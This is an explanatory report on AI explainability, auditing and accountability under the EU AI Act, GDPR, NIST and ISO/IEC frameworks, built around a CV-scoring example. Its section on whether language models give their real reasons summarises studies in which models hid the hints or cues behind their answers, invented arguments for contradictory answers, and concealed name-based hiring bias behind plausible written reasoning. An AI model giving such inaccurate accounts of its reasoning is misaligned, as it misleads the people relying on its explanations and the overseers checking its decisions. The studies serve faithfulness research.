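One common way to explain such a result uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings fairly among cooperating players. Here, they divide the 40 lost points among the three factors. The calculation adds the factors to a flawless CV one at a time and records how many points the score drops with each addition. It repeats this for every possible order, and each factor's Shapley value is its average drop.

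| Order of adding the factors | Cost of the gap | Cost of short experience | Cost of the missing keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, experience, keyword | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Gap, keyword, experience | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Experience, gap, keyword | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Experience, keyword, gap | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Keyword, gap, experience | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Keyword, experience, gap | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 | 10 |

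The gap removes 30 points if it comes before short experience and none if it comes after, for an average of 15. Short experience also averages 15, because it removes 30 points only if it comes before the gap. The keyword removes 10 in every order. The three values add up to 40, the total number of points lost.

Another common method removes one factor at a time from the applicant's real CV. Without the gap she would still score 40, because short experience alone lowers the score by 30 points. Without the short experience she would also score 40, because of the gap. With the keyword she would score 50 and pass. This method therefore assigns 0 to the gap, 0 to short experience and 10 to the keyword.

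An employer using Shapley values would name the gap and short experience as the main reasons for the rejection, while one using removal would name only the keyword. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because Shapley values divide up the points she lost, while removal measures what she would have gained from a single change.

Even the Shapley values depend on whom the rejected applicant is compared with. Suppose the job attracts mostly graduates, so the employer compares her with a typical applicant who has short experience, no gap and the right keyword, and who scores 50. She differs only in having a gap, which doesn't lower her score any further, and in lacking the keyword, which lowers it by 10. The Shapley values are now 0, 0 and 10, the same as for removal.

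### Testing the two explanations

Using the original values, the definitions and rights give the following results:

| Definition or right | Naming the gap and short experience | Naming only the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, explainability | Partial: omits the rule that either factor costs the full 30 points | Poor: omits the 30-point deduction |
| NIST, interpretability | Gives a reason but not the meaning of a score of 40 | The same |
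| ISO/IEC 22989 | Passes if "important" factors are those that cost the most points | Passes if "important" factors are those that would have changed the result alone |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A rationale but not a justification | A rationale but not a justification |
| OECD Principle 1.3 | Helps her contest two factors but not see how to pass | Shows how to pass but hides two factors she could contest |
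| AI Act, Article 86 | Arguably gives the main elements, but not the system's role | The same |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Identifies most of the data used, but not the principle applied | Resembles the CJEU's counterfactual, but omits most of the data used |

ISO/IEC 22989 doesn't define "important" and Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", so neither settles what counts as an explanation. To satisfy Article 86, both explanations would also need a sentence about the system's role, such as "we reject everyone who scores below 50 without reading their CV".

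Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, each explanation can be a rationale because it names real causes, but neither is a justification because neither names enough to justify a rejection. A rejection requires the missing keyword and a gap, short experience or both. An applicant with a gap and short experience who included the keyword would score 50 and pass. An applicant whose only fault was the missing keyword would also pass, with a score of 70.

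The specification also includes "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the system's actual decisions match the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect. Both explanations have low behavioural accuracy. If the applicant took the Shapley values at face value, she might expect that explaining away her gap would raise her score by 15 points to 55, a pass, but she would still score 40. If she took the removal values at face value, she might expect no benefit from correcting both the gap and her experience, but she would score 70.

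Suppose the software failed to read one of her jobs, and this error created both the gap and the short experience. If the employer named only the missing keyword, she would have no reason to check her employment history. She might add the keyword next time and never discover that she had a strong objection to the original decision.

A better explanation would be "You started with 80 points and needed 50. You lost 30 for a gap, short experience or both, and 10 for a missing keyword." This describes the rule the software applied, and almost anyone could understand it. Few real systems are this simple. With ten factors, exact Shapley values are averages over more than 3.6 million orderings of the factors, so software often estimates them.

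### How often explanation methods disagree

Researchers have found similar disagreements in real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their everyday work. The researchers then compared six post hoc methods on four datasets, covering criminal records, credit applications, news articles and images. They measured, among other things, how many of the most important features two methods shared and whether the methods ranked them in the same order. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists tended to resolve conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

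The counterfactual explanations suggested by the CJEU have the same problem. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), Brughmans, Melis and Martens applied 12 methods to two types of model on 40 datasets, produced more than 190,000 explanations, and found high levels of disagreement. Someone choosing among several counterfactuals could often include or exclude a particular feature.

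As the CV example shows, two methods can disagree because they measure different things, and any one of several changes may be enough to reverse a decision. These studies therefore don't show that most of the explanations were false. But the frameworks rarely specify which measure a company should use, so a company can choose the method whose result suits it best.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

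An employer might instead ask a language model to assess CVs and write down its reasons. The model can produce fluent explanations at almost no cost, but the reasons it gives may not be what determined its assessments.

In an early test, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with irrelevant cues, such as sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)", or a suggested wrong answer (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). The cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answers favoured by the cues, and only one mentioned a cue.

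Models that reason at length before answering did better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Tests that use artificial hints may exaggerate how often models give unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. It checked whether models consistently favoured "yes" or "no" and invented arguments to support contradictory answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7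 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This method catches only unfaithful reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so the true rates could be higher.

In the experiment most relevant to employers, Karvonen and Marks asked models to screen CVs that differed in the race or gender suggested by the candidate's name (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, generally in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so a rejected candidate who read it would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

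Researchers have also compared a model's account with its internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. That account justifies the answer but does not give the rationale, which is the process the model used to reach it.

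Developers have since replaced all these models, so an employer can't use the percentages to estimate how often a current model omits its real reasons. But they do show that sounding convincing isn't evidence that an explanation is accurate. Before relying on a model's stated reasons to comply with the GDPR, an employer should at least test them, for example by changing the name on a CV and checking whether the score changes.

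### Whether an explanation must reproduce the computation

One objection to these findings is that they rest on the wrong standard for explanations. A legal explanation is meant to let someone challenge a decision, which doesn't require reproducing the model's computation. A recruiter can't describe what happened in her brain either, but if she writes "you don't have a driving licence", a candidate who has one can object.

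The law largely supports this view. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and it regarded a complex formula as too hard to understand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise calls for explanations under Article 86 that let consumers challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide to Article 86 on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, says an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

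An explanation doesn't need to be fully faithful, and requiring that would probably produce a document no applicant could use. But it should include what the applicant needs to contest the decision. The applicant whose job history the software misread doesn't need the formula, but she needs to know that the software counted a gap and short experience against her. If the employer names only the keyword, she can't make the challenge that the explanation is supposed to support.

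To apply this standard, a company could suppose that each fact that affected the score was wrong and ask whether the applicant could discover the error from the explanation. It should also consider facts in combination, since correcting one at a time would miss the misread job. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the company may have to group related facts, such as those from a person's employment history. If the explanation is still too long or vague to use, the company has a good reason to choose a simpler model for decisions that people are entitled to contest.

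## What makes an AI system auditable

An employer's explanation lets a rejected job applicant question one decision. It can't show her whether the software treats other applicants fairly, and she usually has to trust that the explanation is true. To check either point, someone has to audit the system by collecting evidence about it and comparing that evidence with stated requirements.

### The parts of an audit

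An audit needs six things:

- an object, such as a model, a finished product or a company's procedures
- criteria for judging it
- records of how people built the object and what it did
- access to those records, and often to the system itself
- an auditor with some independence from the people responsible for the object
- someone who receives the findings and can act on them.

People often agree that a system needs an audit without agreeing on what to audit. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues note in *Auditing AI* that it remains unclear precisely which components auditors should examine. An audit can also cover a company that buys AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an industry document, has auditors check how such a company assesses its suppliers.

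An audit's result can depend on the criteria chosen. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites a 2016 audit in which the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The vendor replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

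Both claims can be true of the same software. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the software wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). It would pass an audit that compares how often flags are right in each group, but fail one that compares how often people who don't reoffend are flagged.

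### Where "auditability" has a definition

The EU's High-Level Expert Group treated auditability as part of accountability. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" and matters most in critical applications. The Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) includes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system. The group tested the list with more than 350 stakeholders and released the final version in July 2020.

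*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, puts traceability under transparency and auditability under accountability. The separation is useful because a company can keep excellent records without letting anyone else see them. But the list is a tool for self-evaluation, and organisations can use whichever parts they choose. A company could truthfully answer that outsiders can audit its system even if no outsider has ever done so.

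The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's 2024 glossary, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar definition but adds a purpose, "to determine whether the system is working as intended". This test is weak on its own, because a hiring tool that marks down employment gaps could work exactly as its maker intended and still discriminate against mothers. The glossary also states that auditability doesn't always require openness about a system's business model or intellectual property.

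Three NIST experts helped write the glossary, but NIST's framework doesn't include auditability among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Under the OECD's Principle 1.5, datasets, processes and decisions should be traceable so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. ISO/IEC 22989 describes the role of an AI auditor but doesn't define auditability.

The AI Act doesn't define auditability either. Recital 27 lists the expert group's seven principles and describes all of them except accountability, which is where the group had put auditability. The Act relies instead on logs, technical documentation and formal assessment.

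Definitions from elsewhere differ mainly on whether audits must be independent. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government AI, defines it as the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes, and covers both internal and external scrutiny. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a course text on an EU website, describes it as "maintaining traceability and accountability throughout the lifecycle". Under that description, a company could call its system auditable because it keeps good records, even if it gave no auditor access to them.

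The frameworks leave different parts of an audit open:

| | Expert group | OECD Principle 1.5 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Algorithms, data and design processes | Outputs, data, processes and decisions | A system's risks and trustworthiness | An organisation's management system | The system and the provider's quality management |
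| Criteria | Seven broad requirements | Open | The organisation chooses | The standard's clauses | The Act's requirements |
| Records | Logs and development records | Traceability suited to the context | Test data, metrics and tools | Policies, risk assessments and evidence of practice | Technical documentation and logs |
| Access | Open | Open | Open | By agreement with the client | Legal powers for authorities and outside assessors |
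| Auditor | Internal or external | Open | Internal or external | An outside certifier | Often the provider itself |
| Recipient | Open | People who make inquiries | Open | The client | Authorities, on request |

### Logs and technical documentation

Suppose a job applicant complains in September about a rejection in March. An auditor would need to know which version of the software scored her, what information it extracted from her CV, what score it gave, what pass mark the employer had set, and whether a recruiter changed the result. If any of this information is missing, the auditor may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

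Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, such as the time of each use and who verified the results. It has no such list for hiring software, so a vendor could argue that its logs are adequate even if they omit the applicant's score.

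Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If a job applicant complains after eight months, the employer might therefore have lawfully deleted them.

Article 11 also requires technical documentation on matters such as the system's design, data, testing and human oversight before the product goes on sale. The provider must keep it for ten years. Documentation describes how the system should work, so it can't replace logs, which record what happened to one applicant. Future AGI describes teams that respond to an audit by writing documents and then find that they have no record of the model's inputs or of what a human reviewer saw. In its example, a team spends two weeks building a spreadsheet that only approximates the missing data. Future AGI sells evaluation software and so has an interest in describing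 this problem, but the problem is plausible. Verma and colleagues also report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### How a certifier audits a management system

ISO (2025) sets the rules for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006. The process has five main steps:

1. The certifier agrees the scope of the audit, calculates how long it will take and chooses a team with suitable expertise.
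2. The client reports any relevant information that it can't show the auditors because it is confidential or sensitive, which could include source code or raw data. The certifier decides whether it can carry out an adequate audit without this information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.
3. The auditors first examine the client's documents and readiness. In a second stage, they check whether staff follow the procedures in practice.
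4. People who did not carry out the audit review the findings and decide whether to issue a certificate.
5. The certifier returns for surveillance audits. Certificates typically last three years and surveillance is annual, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications.

To keep certifiers independent, the rules bar them from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also can't perform these clients' internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection". However, the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

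Each auditor must have worked for at least four years in IT or data protection and at least one with AI systems. One year seems short for judging whether a company has tested a complex model properly. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring that the team as a whole knows the client's technology and can identify the management system failures behind signs of serious harm to people.

ISO published these rules in July 2025, after several companies had obtained certificates. AI CERTs lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the certified organisations. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a company announcement on ITWeb, reports that both the British and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI.

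The certificate must identify the version of the client's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the client has adopted from the standard and justifies any omissions. Two certified companies may have adopted different controls, so a buyer should ask for this statement. The certificate must also make clear that it doesn't authorise product labelling, so a company can advertise that its management system is certified, but not that its chatbot is "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

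This restriction reflects the fact that the auditors examine procedures. Suppose a vendor tests each version of its CV-scoring software for bias and finds that the latest one rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The managers assess the risk, record it and accept it until the next release. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the vendor followed its procedures, even though the software still treats women unfairly.

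### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment must establish whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 determines who carries it out. An outside assessor is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
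|---|---|
| Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and elections | The provider |
| Annex III biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other Annex III biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority for some police, migration and EU uses |
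| AI in most products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

The maker of a CV scorer therefore assesses its own product. Article 43 gives notified bodies no role in employment or education, although Verma and colleagues list both among the areas in which these bodies evaluate systems. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by the limited experience of outside certifiers in these areas. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to both areas.

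To assess its own system, a provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. It then compares the technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and confirms that the system's design process and the plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further evidence or tests, and can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can see the training and test data where relevant, but it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them and has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking.

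ISO/IEC 12792 calls a company's statement about its own conformity a "declaration" and an independent body's statement a "certification". A CE mark on hiring software will usually rest on a declaration about the product, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate rests on an independent body's check of the company. A buyer who sees both might assume that an independent expert has tested the software, but neither requires such a test.

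Providers don't have to complete these assessments until the postponed high-risk rules take effect, but they may struggle to know what to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* describes concrete links between the Act's requirements and verifiable checks as still limited, and suggests that this contributes to uneven readiness among member states.

### What regulators can examine

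Self-assessment is easier to trust if a regulator can repeat it. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules in each member state, full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

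These powers are stronger than a certifier's. A company that refuses to show a certifier its data may not get a certificate, while one that refuses a lawful request from an authority can be fined. But an authority must first decide to investigate, so a self-assessed hiring tool could be on the market for years without anyone outside the company opening its technical documentation.

### Assessment by people outside the development team

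NIST has neither a certificate nor a formal assessment procedure. *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework, recommends regular assessments involving internal experts who weren't front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" lets a company follow the recommendation using only its own staff. NIST also suggests checking whether testers have enough independence and resources. For example, a tester who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date might not be independent enough.

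Internal auditors can examine a system before release, see confidential material and ask colleagues to fix faults immediately. But Verma and colleagues find that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. External audits are more objective, but one that starts after release may not find a fault until it has harmed people.

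Developers of the most powerful models are now expected to use outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

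The evaluators depend heavily on the developer. In August 2025, the non-profit METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had begun before the model's release. OpenAI gave METR information about the model's training and access to its reasoning, which many outside testers can't see. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report, a condition METR disclosed. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish is less independent than a certifier or notified body, although it may know far more about how the model behaves.

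### What happens to the findings

People affected by a system rarely see an audit report. In ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the report goes to the client, and outsiders can learn little more than whether the certificate is valid and what it covers. Under the AI Act, providers keep the technical documentation for the authorities and don't have to publish it. The Australian Government favours publishing audit results to build public trust, and New York City makes employers publish a summary of the bias audits it requires for some hiring tools.

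A company may have good reason to keep some findings private, such as a security flaw it hasn't fixed. But if audit results aren't published, it's difficult to compare auditors or learn which ones miss serious problems. A published summary could give the criteria, the auditor's access, the version tested and the main results without revealing source code or personal data.

### Whether two auditors would reach the same result

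In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 ways of classifying AI risks and argue that, as a result, regulators can't readily compare the work of different auditors. Almost all the classifications name risks without explaining how to test for them. The three work for Eticas, an auditing company, and demonstrate its own method on one risk, the leaking of personal information.

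One example uses published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The test puts email addresses in the prompt and measures how often the model reveals them. The model revealed them 0% of the time when the prompt included no examples of such a leak, 51% of the time with one example, and 84% with three. An auditor who ran only the first test would find no leaks, while one who ran only the last would find a severe problem. The average, 45%, would hide how sharply the model's protection weakened after only a few examples.

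Eticas converts each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst one. The three rates score 1, 4 and 5, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. Another auditor could find the same rates but choose different thresholds. Eticas itself uses two sets of thresholds. A rate of 60% gets the highest severity score when a model reveals information from the user's prompt, but 30% is enough when it reveals personal data memorised in training, because the user may not know that the data is there.

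These choices are defensible, and publishing them lets others disagree. But Eticas discloses the full method only for worked examples and keeps most of its other thresholds private as part of its business. A customer who receives a C for a risk outside those examples can't easily tell whether a competing auditor would have given the same system a B. The example also doesn't show how often auditors disagree. Measuring that would require separate teams to audit the same system without seeing each other's results.

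Narrow questions probably help auditors reach the same conclusions. The pairs of researchers who scored companies on the yes-or-no indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index usually agreed, but they were checking what companies had disclosed. Auditors of a system's behaviour must also choose the tests, the data and the highest acceptable failure rate.

### Certified processes and tested products

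Critics of management-system certification argue that it reveals little about how a product behaves. The example of the biased CV scorer supports their point. Its vendor could hold regular risk meetings and keep its certificate while the software treated women unfairly, so knowing about the meetings is of little use to an applicant.

The main reply is that a product test can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the product. The model in the Eticas example is an old version of GPT-4, so its grade hardly applies to what OpenAI sells now. A company with sound procedures should test each new version and respond to the results, and a certifier returns every year to check. In comments collected by the US telecommunications agency NTIA for a report on AI accountability, one firm recommended an audit after every major update to an algorithm. That would keep the results current, but it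 could be very expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

Product tests aren't enough, for the reason given in the reply, but a process audit can't replace them, because a company can follow a poor testing procedure consistently for years. The AI Act partly combines the two approaches. Its conformity assessment covers both the system and the provider's quality management, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so a system that keeps learning could still drift some way from the version assessed.

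ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a product certifier to use an existing management-system certificate to avoid repeating work. An employer choosing a CV scorer could similarly treat the vendor's certificate as a reason to expect that test results exist, then ask for the results for the version it is about to buy, including who ran the tests and what failure rate they considered acceptable.

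## Who is accountable, to whom and for what

An auditor may find that a hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, but the finding changes nothing unless someone has to answer for it. The OECD, ISO/IEC, NIST and the EU all call this obligation accountability. Most of their texts do not specify who may demand answers or what happens if those answers are unsatisfactory.

### Bovens's test

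Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a manager, an auditor, a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but researchers now also apply his definition to AI.

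The definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but no particular forum has to read the report or respond to it. A company that consults patients before designing a product lets them participate, but accountability concerns what the company has already done.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. But he accepts that bad publicity can count as a consequence, and the forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure may still be effective if parliament then acts. A voluntary framework could therefore meet his definition without fines.

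### What the definitions contain

The OECD's Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles and the context. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* adds a third factor, their ability to act. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool would thus be accountable for how its doctors use the tool, but probably not for training data it never saw. When the OECD (2024) updated the principles, it moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the principle on robustness to this one. Traceability should allow "responses to inquiry", but the principle doesn't specify who may inquire.

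The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* page also explains why the principle uses the word "accountability". Liability generally refers to adverse legal implications, and responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability implies an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides an actor's conduct and allows it to explain its decisions. If something goes wrong, the actor should also act to improve future outcomes. This is sensible to expect of a company, but it leaves the company to decide whether it has done enough, whereas in Bovens's model somebody else makes that judgement.

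ISO/IEC has changed its definition of accountability. Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a page made for an ISO/IEC working group, reproduces both versions. A 2020 technical report defined accountability as a property that ensures that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". This is closer to traceability, because a hospital would meet the definition if its logs showed which doctor had approved each AI-written letter, even if nobody ever looked at the logs.

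ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines accountability as the "state of being accountable" and separately defines "accountable" as answerable for actions, decisions and performance. One note ties accountability to an allocated responsibility, which can come from regulation, an agreement or delegation. Under a second note, whoever is accountable must answer to another party according to "particular criteria". This is the only one of the definitions that clearly includes a forum, but it doesn't mention consequences, and it allows the forum to be the company's own management.

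NIST discusses accountability and transparency together in section 3.4 of its framework, but defines only transparency. It considers accountability necessary for trustworthy AI and notes that accountability "presupposes transparency". It advises organisations to consider the role of each AI actor when they seek accountability for an outcome, and developers and deployers to consider adjusting their practices when life or liberty is at stake.

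The playbook that accompanies the framework comes closer to defining accountability. According to NIST's *Govern*, accountability "ensures that a specific team and individual is responsible" for managing AI risks. Executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks, and NIST suggests that organisations manage testing separately from development. Organisations can also ask whether the person who receives complaints has the authority to modify, limit or stop the system, since someone without that authority can be blamed for the system but can do little about it.

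Accountability is the one principle that Recital 27 of the AI Act lists without explaining (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). The omission is odd because the recital summarises the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which did explain the principle. Their explanation covered auditability, the reporting of negative effects, trade-offs between principles, and redress for people harmed by a system.

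| Text | Who answers? | To whom? | Can the forum question and judge? | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principle 1.5 | AI actors, according to role | Not specified | It can inquire; no mention of judgement | The actor should improve future outcomes |
| ISO/IEC technical report (2020) | Any entity | Nobody | No | None |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Whoever has an allocated responsibility | Another person or entity | Yes, by implication, using "particular criteria" | None specified |
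| NIST section 3.4 | AI actors, according to role | Not specified | Not specified | None specified |
| NIST playbook | A named team and individual, and executives | Mainly management | Yes, inside the organisation; NIST also suggests letting affected people contest outcomes | None specified |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None specified |

None of these texts fully meets Bovens's test. A company that follows them can still be accountable if a regulator, court or customer supplies what is missing.

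### Accountability inside the company

The AI Act creates accountability through separate duties and powers rather than defining it. For example, according to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must have a quality management system that includes "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". This framework must cover every other part of the quality management system, from design and testing to incident reports and communication with authorities.

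The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives an example of an accountability framework in the form of a table of tasks and job titles. Someone with a legal background handles the compliance strategy, a quality manager handles reports of serious incidents, and a member of the human resources team handles resources. AESIA also recommends recording these responsibilities in job descriptions where appropriate. Such records would help an investigator find the right person quickly, but the table doesn't show who may question that person or what happens if they do the work badly.

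Small companies can have a simpler quality management system if it is still rigorous enough to make their products comply. Banks and other financial institutions meet most of Article 17, including the part on accountability, by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A European standard for these systems, EN 18286, was available by July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The duty to have a quality management system takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

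Internal accountability lets a manager question a developer before a product harms anyone and see material that the company would never publish, but the manager usually shares the company's interests. Suppose a vendor's tests show that its CV scorer rejects qualified women too often. The developer reports this to the board, which questions him and decides to sell the product anyway. The developer has answered to the board, and the board could have disciplined him, so their relation passes Bovens's test even though the women whom the software rejects had no part in it.

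### Regulators, complaints and fines

External accountability means answering to someone outside the organisation. Under the AI Act, this is mainly a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, order a company to correct or withdraw a product, and impose fines. This relationship meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

Affected people are in a weaker position. Article 86 entitles some of them to an explanation, and Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to the authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant an investigation, a decision or news of the outcome. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority has to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three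 months.

Fines may deter the company from doing the same thing again, but the money doesn't go to the person harmed, and the Act gives that person no right to compensation.

| Forum | What can it ask for? | Can it judge? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's management | Anything from its staff | Yes | Change the product; discipline or dismiss staff |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents, data and, in some cases, source code | Yes | Order a correction or withdrawal; impose fines |
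| Affected person | An explanation of some decisions | Not with legal effect | Complain or sue |
| Court hearing a product liability claim | Relevant evidence | Yes | Order compensation |

Internal and external accountability can reinforce each other. A board that expects questions from a regulator has good reason to find out which managers could answer them, and a company that has already done this gives the regulator better answers.

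### How duties move along the supply chain

A regulator must also know which company to hold accountable. The AI Act starts with the provider, but the role can pass to another company. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract
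- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. If a software company sells a general writing assistant and a recruitment agency adapts it to rank job applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It takes on the duties of testing, documentation and conformity assessment, although it may know little about how the assistant works.

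The original provider must therefore help. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific in July 2026. Where relevant, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The software company could say this in its terms of use, and the agency would then be accountable for a product it might be unable to document.

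The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for hiring. But it also gives every maker of general software a reason to include the sentence, even if it expects or welcomes such uses. If the agency can't get the information, it should use another product, because it can't lawfully sell a high-risk system it can't assess.

The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

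Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A company that fine-tunes a model with 1% of that power would not normally become its provider, even if the model then behaved quite differently. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that such a modification complies. Possibly nobody would update the model's documentation. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities in the supply chain and on substantial modification of high-risk systems, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

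### What civil liability adds

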